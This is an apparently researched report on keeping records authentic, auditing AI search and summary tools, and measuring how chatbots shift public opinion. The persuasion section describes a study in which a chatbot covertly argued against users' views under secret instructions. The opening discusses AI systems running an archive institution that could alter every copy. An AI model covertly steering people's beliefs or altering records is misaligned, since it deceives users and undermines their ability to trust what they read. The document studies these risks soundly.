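Deliberate action is the main danger in the cases described above, and the paper's remedy for it is extreme. In its scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. AI systems would run the institution, check one another and regularly return to earlier, tested versions of themselves. The paper presents the preservation of information as a solid part of its case, and the AI systems' continued faithfulness to the original goals as less certain.

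Such an institution would be a dangerous keeper of historical records. It could protect every copy from outsiders, but it could also alter them all, leaving outsiders with no unaltered copy to compare. The paper warns that a very stable institution with badly chosen values could be an existential risk.

A much weaker arrangement is enough for a century. If the chance of losing every copy is 1 in 10,000 a year, as it was with the fifth holder, the chance over 100 years is about 1 per cent. This assumes that the risks stay the same and that somebody at each institution keeps checking the files, replacing lost copies and finding a successor when an institution closes.

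## Finding and checking records through AI tools

In 2031, all four holders of the 2021 survey file may still have identical copies and proof of its date. That will not help the official if an AI assistant answers the question about past opinion without using the file and the official accepts the answer without checking it. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that about 10 per cent of people in a Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news.

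An intact archive therefore does little to protect people who use it only through AI search, summaries and transcripts. These tools can fail in four main ways, shown here with made-up examples.

| Failure | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented record | An assistant cites a ministry survey that never took place | The archive's catalogue |
| True record left out | It finds three polls from 2021 but misses the largest, which exists only as a scan | A search by other means |
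| Distorted summary | It reports 55 per cent support for nuclear power, but the question was about keeping existing reactors open | The original questionnaire |
| AI text filed as the original | A model's summary of a public meeting sits in the ministry's files as the minutes | The recording, if anyone kept it |

### Collections too large to read

Researchers can't realistically avoid AI altogether, because many collections are too large for people to read. The Industry Documents Library in San Francisco holds some 150 million pages from tobacco, chemical and other companies, most of them released through lawsuits. Akselrad and Proctor (2026) write that a quick reader would need thousands of years to get through them. Their paper, *INDRA*, describes a research tool they built on Anthropic's Claude.

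Keyword search can handle the volume but finds only the words a researcher thinks of. INDRA can also search by meaning, so a query about "phthalate migration" can find a memo that mentions only "plasticizer leaching". Keyword search is better for code words. A researcher who knows that cigarette companies wrote "YAS" for "young adult smoker" can retrieve every instance, while a language model might not treat the term as important.

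Chatbots can also be more accurate than the tools they replace. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

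### Invented records

In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a large archive on armed conflict, warned the public about false references to its holdings. Its *Important notice* explains that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports that users had looked for the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, neither of which exists.

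The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates about 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these questions contain invented citations, but each false citation can take up a lot of staff time. A librarian can quickly check whether a journal exists, but it is much harder to prove that a letter or diary does not exist, because a real one may survive in only one copy. The library plans to limit how long its staff spend on these searches.

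The ICRC's further claim that chatbots cannot indicate that no information exists is too strong, since INDRA is set up to reply that it cannot answer when the selected documents don't mention a person. The quality of a chatbot's answers depends largely on whether it is given the documents. When Akselrad and Proctor asked Claude Sonnet 5 about the industry archives without supplying documents, 65 per cent of its responses contained quotations that nobody could verify, and none gave a working document number.

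AI tools also make errors when citing published papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 10.2 and 98.4 per cent of responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3 per cent of responses were fabricated and 31.8 per cent were correct in every detail. Many of the rest named a real paper but got some of its authors wrong, typically keeping the first author and inventing the others. A reader who can't find a reference by author may therefore still find a real paper by searching for the title.

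An invented citation that passes peer review becomes part of the scholarly record, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out, and later readers may take it as evidence that the work exists. Models could also learn such citations and repeat them, but this seems uncommon so far. The biomedical study found that models rarely reproduced fabrications already in the literature and usually made up new ones.

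### Records left out

An omission is harder to notice, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. The best recent evidence comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting in six languages from 9 to 22 February 2026.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
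| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model | 69.0% |

These high scores come from multiple-choice questions, which people rarely ask. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day test in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent to about 71 per cent.

Most of the mistakes came from the search, not from misreading. In 38.8 per cent of the errors the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 32.7 per cent it had found a different source on the same topic. These shares are approximate, because the three language models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5 per cent of them. In one case, a BBC article in Hindi gave Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant crews as 7 per cent, but the chatbots answered from English sources that put it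 at 10 to 12 per cent. Accuracy was 79 per cent for Hindi and at least 89 per cent for every other language.

A publisher's restrictions can have the same effect. The BBC tries to block AI companies' crawlers, and three of the six models cited it in at most 0.2 per cent of their answers, even though every question came from a BBC article. They often reached the right answer through other outlets. But if newspapers block both AI companies and the Internet Archive, an assistant in 2031 may have to rely on whatever secondary accounts remain to describe what people thought in 2021.

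A specialised tool can miss records too. INDRA analyses about five scholarly books' worth of text at a time, so the researcher's search terms largely determine what the model reads. Poor transcription hides other records. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard text-recognition program garbled a handwritten page from a civil rights archive and left out parts of a printed one. A search for a name will not find a letter in which the program misread that name.

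### Distorted summaries

An assistant can find the right record and still misrepresent it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, and published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent, according to the broadcasters' association AIB in *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

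These figures look much worse than those of Suzgun and colleagues, partly because the journalists also counted missing or misleading attributions. EBU (2025) reports that Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The assistants seem to be improving. The EBU and BBC found that the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent on questions about the BBC's own journalism, the only part comparable with an earlier study.

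Leaving out a qualification is a common kind of distortion. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to the whole country. A summary of the 2021 survey could similarly give a regional result as a national one.

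A summary can also mislead even when every quotation in it is correct. In one session Akselrad and Proctor gave INDRA extracts from more than a hundred issues of Exxon's employee magazines. INDRA concluded that Exxon had treated climate as "an actively debated but taken-seriously physical phenomenon". That was how the company described itself, but historians have shown from other evidence that by the 1980s it was working to undermine the scientific consensus. The tool could not allow for the company's motives because it was instructed to use only the documents supplied. Proctor has testified against cigarette makers and is not a neutral reader of corporate archives, but anyone who summarised only a company's own magazines would face the same problem.

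### AI text filed as the original

The failures described so far leave the original record intact. The damage lasts longer when a model's text enters the file and nobody keeps the material it was based on. The charity CARE (2026), citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 85 local authorities in Britain use AI transcription tools in social care, and that some official records have contained false warnings that a person was suicidal.

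The institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities (Browne Jacobson, *AI transcription in social work records*, 2026), so its study shows that such errors happen but not how often. Social workers also reported benefits. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) argues on the institute's behalf that the tools could give them considerably more time with the people in their care, provided somebody reviews the output properly.

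Review does not remove every problem. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins draws on a career in policing and safeguarding to argue that a summary can contain no false statement and still turn a witness's hesitation into confident official language. If a reviewer corrects the draft, the correction usually leaves no trace, so readers of the finished file can't tell whether the tool was reliable or someone fixed its mistakes.

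The methods for protecting records do not catch this. Archivists would normally presume that a summary in a working case file is authentic, and a hash and timestamp would correctly show that nobody had changed it since.

Hopkins proposes that public bodies keep the source and the model's draft, record who changed what, and link important statements to the place in the source that supports them. The draft may be the most valuable of these for a researcher studying AI's influence, because comparing it with the final version shows how much of the model's wording officials accepted. But keeping recordings of social workers' visits would put private conversations at risk, so an authority may have to restrict access to the recordings or delete them after a set period.

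### Checking one reference

Suppose an assistant tells the official that 55 per cent of the public supported nuclear power in 2021, and gives a catalogue number. Like any citation, the number is useful only if someone follows it. Aydin and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

1. Look up the number in the archive's own catalogue, without using the assistant's link. If it is not there, search by title, date and creator.
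2. Open the stored original and read the question as well as the answer.
3. Calculate the file's hash and compare it with one published somewhere the assistant's maker does not control.
4. Search the catalogue again with a tool that uses no language model, to look for records that the assistant missed.
5. Write down what was not found, with the search terms, the collections and the date.

The second step would reveal a real quotation that the assistant credited to the wrong document. When Akselrad and Proctor loaded Claude Sonnet 5 with documents but left out INDRA's safeguards, it misattributed 5.1 per cent of real quotations with a light load and 9.2 per cent with a heavy one. INDRA's rate was about 0.5 per cent. INDRA compares each quotation with the stored text using an ordinary script, not a language model.

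INDRA also has the kind of search needed for the fourth step. It counts words directly, and found no use of "anthropogenic" in INDRA's whole collection of fossil fuel company magazines. Transcription errors can make such a count wrong. INDRA warns users when a text looks badly garbled, but it cannot detect when the transcription program has replaced one real word with another.

Failing to find a record does not prove that it never existed. The ICRC notes that a reference may be incomplete or that another institution may hold the document, and a missing reference does not mean the ICRC is hiding something. A record may also be closed to the public. The ICRC's archives are open only for the years 1863 to 1975, according to an ICRC blog post. The official should therefore write "not found in these collections on this date", which will save the next person from repeating the search.

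### Auditing a tool

A library that relies on an AI search tool should know how often the tool fails. Suppose the tool returns 900 records about nuclear power from a national archive. An auditor checks a random sample of 300 against the originals and finds that all 300 exist, are relevant and match the tool's description.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is 4.9 per cent, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

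INDRA's makers found no fabricated quotations among 3,643. The same shortcut would put the rate below about 0.08 per cent, but this limit is probably too low, because the shortcut assumes independent checks and many of the quotations came from the same documents. Before showing quotations to the user, the tool also deletes any that its script cannot match, so the result mostly shows that the script works on documents like these.

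Neither calculation covers records that the tool never returned. To measure omissions, the auditor has to know some of the right answers in advance. A librarian can open boxes at random, without using the tool, until they have found 60 genuine records about nuclear power, and then write test questions that each record should answer. Because these records are already in the archive, nobody needs to add fake ones.

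Suppose the tool finds 45 of the 60, or 75 per cent. If its 900 results are likewise three-quarters of what exists, the archive holds about 1,200 relevant records and the tool has missed about 300. This estimate is rough because only 60 records were planted, and the number missed could plausibly be from 170 to 530. Even so, the tool has clearly failed this second test, although it passed the first with no errors.

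The results for each type of record may be more useful than the total. If the tool found 38 of 40 typed records but only 7 of 20 handwritten ones, the library knows that people still have to search the handwritten records themselves. The librarian should not choose the 60 records by keyword search, because that would leave out records that are hard to find by keyword. Those may be hard for the tool to find too, and the test would then overstate the tool's performance.

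The auditor should also put false details into some questions about real events, since an official who misremembers the date of a survey could easily do the same by mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues did this, models that had answered 88 to 96 per cent of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70 per cent of the altered ones right, and the weakest based its answer on the false detail 64 per cent of the time.

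An audit goes out of date when a company replaces its model, so the auditor should repeat the whole test after every update. The auditor should also ask each question several times, because answers vary from one attempt to the next.

### How archives use AI themselves

Archives also use AI to decide which records to keep and to describe them. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of work up to 2020, explains that the volume of digital records is making selection by hand less and less feasible. It describes programs trained to reproduce experts' decisions about which emails had business value, and others that check files for private information before an archive releases them. Transkribus, a program that many archives use, turns handwriting into searchable text.

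Mistakes in selection are worse than mistakes in search, because an archive cannot recover what it has deleted. Suppose a program rejects 800,000 of a ministry's emails, and an archivist checks 300 at random and finds nothing worth keeping. The error rate is probably below 1 per cent, but the archive could still lose up to 8,000 emails worth keeping. A program might also discard messages that seem trivial now but would later show how officials had begun to use chatbots. An archive can limit this loss by keeping a random sample of what the program rejects.

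InterPARES, the project behind the benchmark requirements for digital records, has studied such uses of AI since 2021 in a phase called InterPARES Trust AI. In *Trusted Data Forever*, Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues (2022) describe a program from one early study that tells the front of a parchment from the back, finds the text and recognises the notary's sign. The project also says that an archive using AI must record paradata, which explain how a record came to be as it is. They cover the tools and procedures that produced or processed the record, how these worked in practice, and who used them. Paradata differ from metadata, which help people find and read a record.

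*AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) gives examples of both technical and organisational paradata. If the ministry's library used AI to transcribe the 20 long conversations it recorded in 2027, it could follow these examples.

| Paradata | For the transcripts |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The name of the transcription program, its version and its settings |
| Evaluation | The share of words it got wrong in samples that a person also transcribed, for each language |
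| Logs | When it processed each recording, and what staff corrected |
| Training data and vendor's documents | What the company supplied, and what it refused to disclose |
| Policy and staff training | Who approved the program, and what staff had to check |

Duranti also recommends preserving the system, including its code and versions. A library that rents a model over the internet usually cannot do this, so its own tests and logs are more important.

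Suppose that in 2030 the staff learn that one version of the program often dropped the word "not" in a particular dialect. They can use the logs to find the transcripts that version produced, then correct them from the recordings. If they had only 20 conversations, they could check them all again, but a national archive with 200,000 would need the logs to narrow the search.

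## Measuring what AI has changed

After finding and checking the 2021 survey, the official still has to compare it with later evidence and work out how much of any difference AI caused. Researchers have already made such comparisons with web text, which archives have been saving for decades.

### AI text on new websites

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that language models had written all or part of about 35 per cent of new websites by mid-2025. Two of the four researchers work at the Internet Archive, and the team took its dated pages from the Wayback Machine.

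They drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 web addresses a month and taking no more than one from each site. For each address they used the oldest saved copy, so that later edits could not affect the result. A program picked the longest paragraph on the page. The researchers dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English, and ran the rest through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that sorts text into AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written.

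They chose Pangram after testing four detectors. It made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but the test used only 20 AI texts and 20 human ones for each range of lengths. A detector with a true error rate of 14 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. The samples from before ChatGPT's release are better evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI text, because it put the share of AI text in them at about zero. Those samples don't show how much AI text it misses.

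The team also tested six common beliefs about how AI text is changing the web. For each belief, they calculated a monthly measure and checked whether it correlated with the amount of AI text. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the measure and the amount of AI text were unrelated.

| As AI text spreads… | Measure | Correlation | p-value | Supported? |
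|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | How similar pages are in meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| False statements become more common | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 | No |
| Pages cite fewer sources | Links to other pages per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | No |
| Text gets longer and says less | How far software can compress the text | 0.02 | 0.89 | No |
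| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | No |

The two positive results are weaker than their p-values suggest. AI text increased over most of the period, so anything else that was increasing would correlate with it, whatever the cause. Only about four of the monthly samples come from before ChatGPT, too few to show whether the web was already becoming more cheerful. Comparing pages with and without AI text avoids this problem. Those with AI text had an average positivity score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the others, and were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning. But AI may not have caused these differences, because people may use it mainly for pages such as advertisements, which were cheerful and alike long before 2022.

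The negative results also need to be read with caution, especially the one on accuracy. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so the sample covered at most 250 articles over the whole period, or fewer than eight a month. A sample that small could miss a considerable rise in errors.

### Testing a detector on old pages

Researchers can also use old pages to measure how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2019 and August 2026. They set their main detector, an open version of Pangram, to flag 1 per cent of the human-written texts in standard tests. They then tried it on web pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent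 of those that mixed English with another language.

The choice of false-alarm rate makes a large difference to the estimate. If a detector flags a share *f* of pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human ones and catches a share *s* of AI ones, the true share of AI pages is (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*). Suppose it flags 30 per cent of a set of mixed-language pages and catches 72 per cent of AI text. The estimated share of AI pages is 41 per cent using the false-alarm rate from the standard tests, but 3 per cent using the rate from the old pages.

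After correcting for such errors, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 per cent of all pages contained AI text in August 2026, and 32.8 per cent of English-language pages. These figures cover every page still online, including old ones, so they are consistent with the 35 per cent for new sites. The share was 27.5 per cent on sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6 per cent on the best-connected sites. If people spend most of their time on well-connected sites, AI text makes up a smaller share of what they read than of all the text online.

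### Repeating an old question

None of this shows what people think. The simplest way to measure a change in opinion is to ask a new sample the old question, word for word, using the original method. Even then the comparison can be misleading, because "nuclear power" may bring to mind an ageing plant in 2021 and a small factory-built reactor in 2031, and because programs may answer in place of people. The official also has to know how large a change must be for the surveys to detect it.

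If each survey has 2,000 respondents and support is near 50 per cent in both, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/2,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/2,000), or 1.58 percentage points. This is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin of error, 3.1 points.

The official would still miss a real change of 3.1 points about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the margin as above it. Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power, meaning that they would detect a real change in four surveys out of five. That requires a multiplier of 2.8, so the smallest change the official can reliably detect is 4.4 points.

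| Real change | People needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 400 |
| 4.4 points | 2,000 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 1 point | About 39,000 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people. These figures assume simple random samples. Face-to-face surveys usually group their interviews in selected neighbourhoods to save on travel, so they need more people for the same precision.

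### Following the same people

A panel study can detect smaller changes because it compares people with themselves. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.7, a panel needs about 12,000 members to detect a shift of 1 point, while two separate surveys would need 39,000 people each.

A panel also reveals changes that cancel out. If chatbots persuade 10 per cent of the public to support nuclear power and another 10 per cent to oppose it, two separate surveys will show no change, but a panel will show that a fifth of the public switched sides. The panel has to begin before the change, because people misremember their earlier opinions.

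Some panel members drop out, and those who change their minds may be more likely to leave. Repeated interviews can also affect members, who may start reading about reactors because they keep being asked about them. A panel can't by itself separate the influence of AI from that of everything else that happened between interviews, even if researchers compare heavy chatbot users with other members.

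### Comparing early and late access

If some people get access to an AI system before others, researchers can use the people who get it later to estimate what would have happened to the first group without it. Suppose a government adds a chatbot to its public information service in the north of the country in 2027 and in the south in 2029. Between 2026 and 2028, support for nuclear power rises from 44 to 50 per cent in the north and from 42 to 45 per cent in the south. Fuel prices and national news presumably affected both regions, so researchers subtract the south's 3-point rise from the north's 6-point rise and attribute the remaining 3 points to the chatbot.

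The subtraction works only if the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. They might not have if the government began in the north because people there were keener on technology. Choosing the first region at random would largely remove that problem, and choosing many small districts at random would be better still. Surveys from 2021 and 2024 could show whether the regions were changing at the same rate before the chatbot arrived, which is a good reason to keep more than one baseline. The estimate will be too low if people in the south read articles that northerners wrote with the chatbot's help.

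The method also needs more data than a simple comparison. Each of the four surveys adds its own sampling error, so with 2,000 people in each, the official could reliably detect only a difference of 6.3 points or more. The 3-point difference in this example could easily be due to chance.

### Word frequencies in papers and speech

Vocabulary is easier to measure than opinion, because scientists and broadcasters have left huge dated records of their words. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) counted words in more than 14 million biomedical abstracts published since 2010. They projected each word's 2021–22 trend forward to 2024 and compared the projection with actual use. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected,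 which suggests that people had used language models on at least that share.

Combining words raised this minimum to 11.1 per cent for a group of 222 rare words and 11.0 per cent for a separate group of ten common words. The type of word also helps to identify the cause. During the Covid pandemic, the words that suddenly became common were nearly all about the subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024 they were nearly all style words, such as "showcasing", and it is hard to think of an event other than the arrival of chatbots that would make biologists use them more.

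Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, get a higher figure from the same idea. By December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts in their collection contained the word "these", against an expected 33 per cent. Even if every abstract that a model had worked on contained the word, at least (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 25 per cent, must have had a model's help. Using hundreds of words together, they estimate that 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers showed signs of a model's help. These estimates include papers in which a model polished only part of the text.

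The expected figure is extrapolated from 2018–2022 and becomes less trustworthy every year. If human writers had come to use "these" in 40 per cent of abstracts without help from language models, the minimum would fall from 25 to 17 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may copy the style of language models, or avoid it, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger. A paper listed in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) has an objection as its title, *Lexical change is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence or its determinants*.

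Speech gives better evidence than writing that people have absorbed a model's vocabulary, because nobody can paste text into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended to April 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers took a weighted average of how often they said other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same course as that of "delve" before ChatGPT was released.

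In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It was slightly less common than expected in sports podcasts, whose speakers had probably read less AI text. When the researchers repeated the wider analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT existed, they found no such rise in the words ChatGPT uses especially often.

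The use of "delve" declined from mid-2024, as people came to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and newer models used it less. By early 2026, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15 per cent below the estimate. A researcher with records only from 2022 and 2026 would have seen a small fall and missed the rise in between. The official has the same problem with surveys from 2021 and 2031, and the library's 2027 interviews would help fill the gap.

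Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used a particular synonym, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern. The test came minutes after the game, so it does not show that the effect lasts, and adopting a chatbot's words does not necessarily mean adopting its opinions.

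### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers hope to use language models to study periods without surveys. An ordinary model is unsuitable because its training data covers later events, and instructions cannot remove what it learned from that data. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich trained only on texts written before fixed dates. They hope such models will extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back in time. A larger model, Talkie, was trained on English text published before 1931, a cut-off that follows from American copyright law, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026).

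An ordinary assistant asked in 2031 about 2021 may shift its account towards the opinions of 2031. A model trained only on text written by the end of 2021 could not do this, but its answers would still not be survey data, because it would have learned from whatever people published and archives happened to keep and digitise, rather than from a sample of people. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating such a model as a person drawn from a past population, partly because the surviving record is biased.

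Asking the model the same question more often does not help establish how many people in 1913 would have agreed. If a researcher asks it 1,000 times and gets 600 favourable answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 3 points, but that margin measures only the randomness in the model's answers.

Later text can also get into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test of such models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The results generally seemed consistent with the models' cut-off dates, but the test could not rule out leaks, because a model's information about an event in 1900 may come from a modern account.

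The models that write most convincingly about the past have also been trained on text from later periods. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language texts and settings from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but commercial models did better at writing their own answers. None was fully persuasive. Historians can use such models to suggest arguments or phrases to look for in the archive, but they would need a real survey from the time to check whether a model represents public opinion accurately.

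### One point or twenty-one

Persuasion experiments give an idea of how large an effect the official should expect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 registered voters from three American states used a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an unaltered chatbot, but at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

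| Treatment | Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 21 points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Two surveys of 2,000 people would easily detect a 21-point shift but would almost certainly miss a 1-point shift. The experiment, with 2,566 people in the covert comparison, could not distinguish a 1-point effect from zero on this yes-or-no measure. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to be statistically significant. A baseline survey should therefore let people say how strongly they agree.

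The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers estimate that even among the people it did reach, the covert chatbot had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users of the covert chatbot were also more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it.

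Open conversations were also persuasive in other experiments. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more effective than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved people by about 12 points when their answers are converted to a 100-point scale. The effect may have been larger because few of them had firm views on basic income.

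The 21-point figure is probably too high for everyday use, because Velez and colleagues measured it right after a conversation they had arranged, and nobody can make ordinary users sit through one. The 1-point figure may be too low for a determined company, which could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, and could keep up the persuasion for years.

The effect on a whole country depends on how many people have such conversations and which side the chatbot takes. If 5 per cent of adults had one open conversation in favour of nuclear power, and the full effect lasted, national support would rise by about 1 point. The official would need 39,000 people in each survey to detect that rise. If chatbots argued against whatever each user already believed, as in the experiment, gains and losses would partly cancel out, and national support might not change at all. So the official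 also needs to know what chatbots were saying and how many people asked them. The library's monthly copies show the chatbots' answers, but only the companies have good figures for how many people asked.

### When a changed belief is a better one

AI's influence may leave a person better informed. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had. Few people would want to reverse that. If chatbots raised support for nuclear power by 5 points, surveys would show the same figures whether the public had learned how little carbon dioxide reactors emit or had heard only one side of the argument.

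The objection is a good reason not to treat every shift as damage. The baseline is still useful, because nobody can judge whether a change was an improvement without knowing that it happened. Distinguishing learning from manipulation takes further evidence, most of which someone has to collect at the time.

| Evidence | Suggests learning | Suggests manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversations, checked for accuracy | True statements, including inconvenient ones | False statements, or true ones chosen from one side |
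| Factual questions asked alongside the opinion question | People's answers become more accurate | Opinion moves but knowledge does not improve |
| The same question put by users with opposite views | Both get the same facts | Each gets whatever will move them |
| The chatbot's instructions | The company publishes them | The company hides an aim that users would object to |
| A later interview, after people hear the missing arguments | Most keep the new view | Many abandon it |

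No row is decisive by itself. In the experiment on basic income, the open chatbot argued for the policy to opponents and against it to supporters, and it shifted both groups' views. Its success therefore did not depend on which side was right. But some participants may have learned something, such as a supporter who had never thought about the cost.

The later interview is also hard to interpret. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were just as persuasive when labeled as written by AI, even though most participants believed the label. People may keep an opinion after learning where it came from because the argument was good, or because they have already made the opinion their own.

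A belief can also become more accurate through a method that people would reject. For example, a chatbot secretly instructed to promote a true claim still deceives its users about its purpose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research measures whether attitudes change, but not whether people consider the outreach legitimate. The library could ask people about both.

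A survey should also record how confident people are in their beliefs. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes chatbot conversations that made people less sure of their political beliefs for up to 21 days, whereas chatbots told to strengthen those beliefs had no detectable effect. A survey that recorded only which side people were on could miss this. Losing confidence might be a sensible response to a good counterargument or the result of somebody deliberately spreading doubt, and the saved conversations would help show which.

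The 2021 survey cannot show which opinion was right. People in 2021 had their own misconceptions, so returning to their views would not necessarily be a correction. Some beliefs can be checked against later events. If the 2021 survey included a question about whether a particular reactor would open by 2030, the official can see how many people were right, and whether heavy users of chatbots made better predictions in later surveys. But no outcome will settle how much risk a town should accept in return for cheaper electricity, and people in 2021 and 2031 could disagree about that without either group being wrong about the facts.

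## Whether the public believes authentic records

If the official publishes the comparison between 2021 and 2031 with the original survey file, its hash and its timestamps, some readers may still reject it. They may distrust the newspaper that reports the story, distrust the ministry, or suspect that someone forged the 2021 file. A hash can help only with the suspicion of forgery. Polls often use the word "trust" for all of these attitudes, although one can change without the others.

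### Trust in news organisations

In September 2026, 33 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, up from a record low of 28 per cent a year earlier. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that trust rose from 8 to 22 per cent among Republicans and fell from 51 to 50 per cent among Democrats. The recovery is small compared with the decline since the 1970s, when 68 to 72 per cent of Americans trusted the media, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.*

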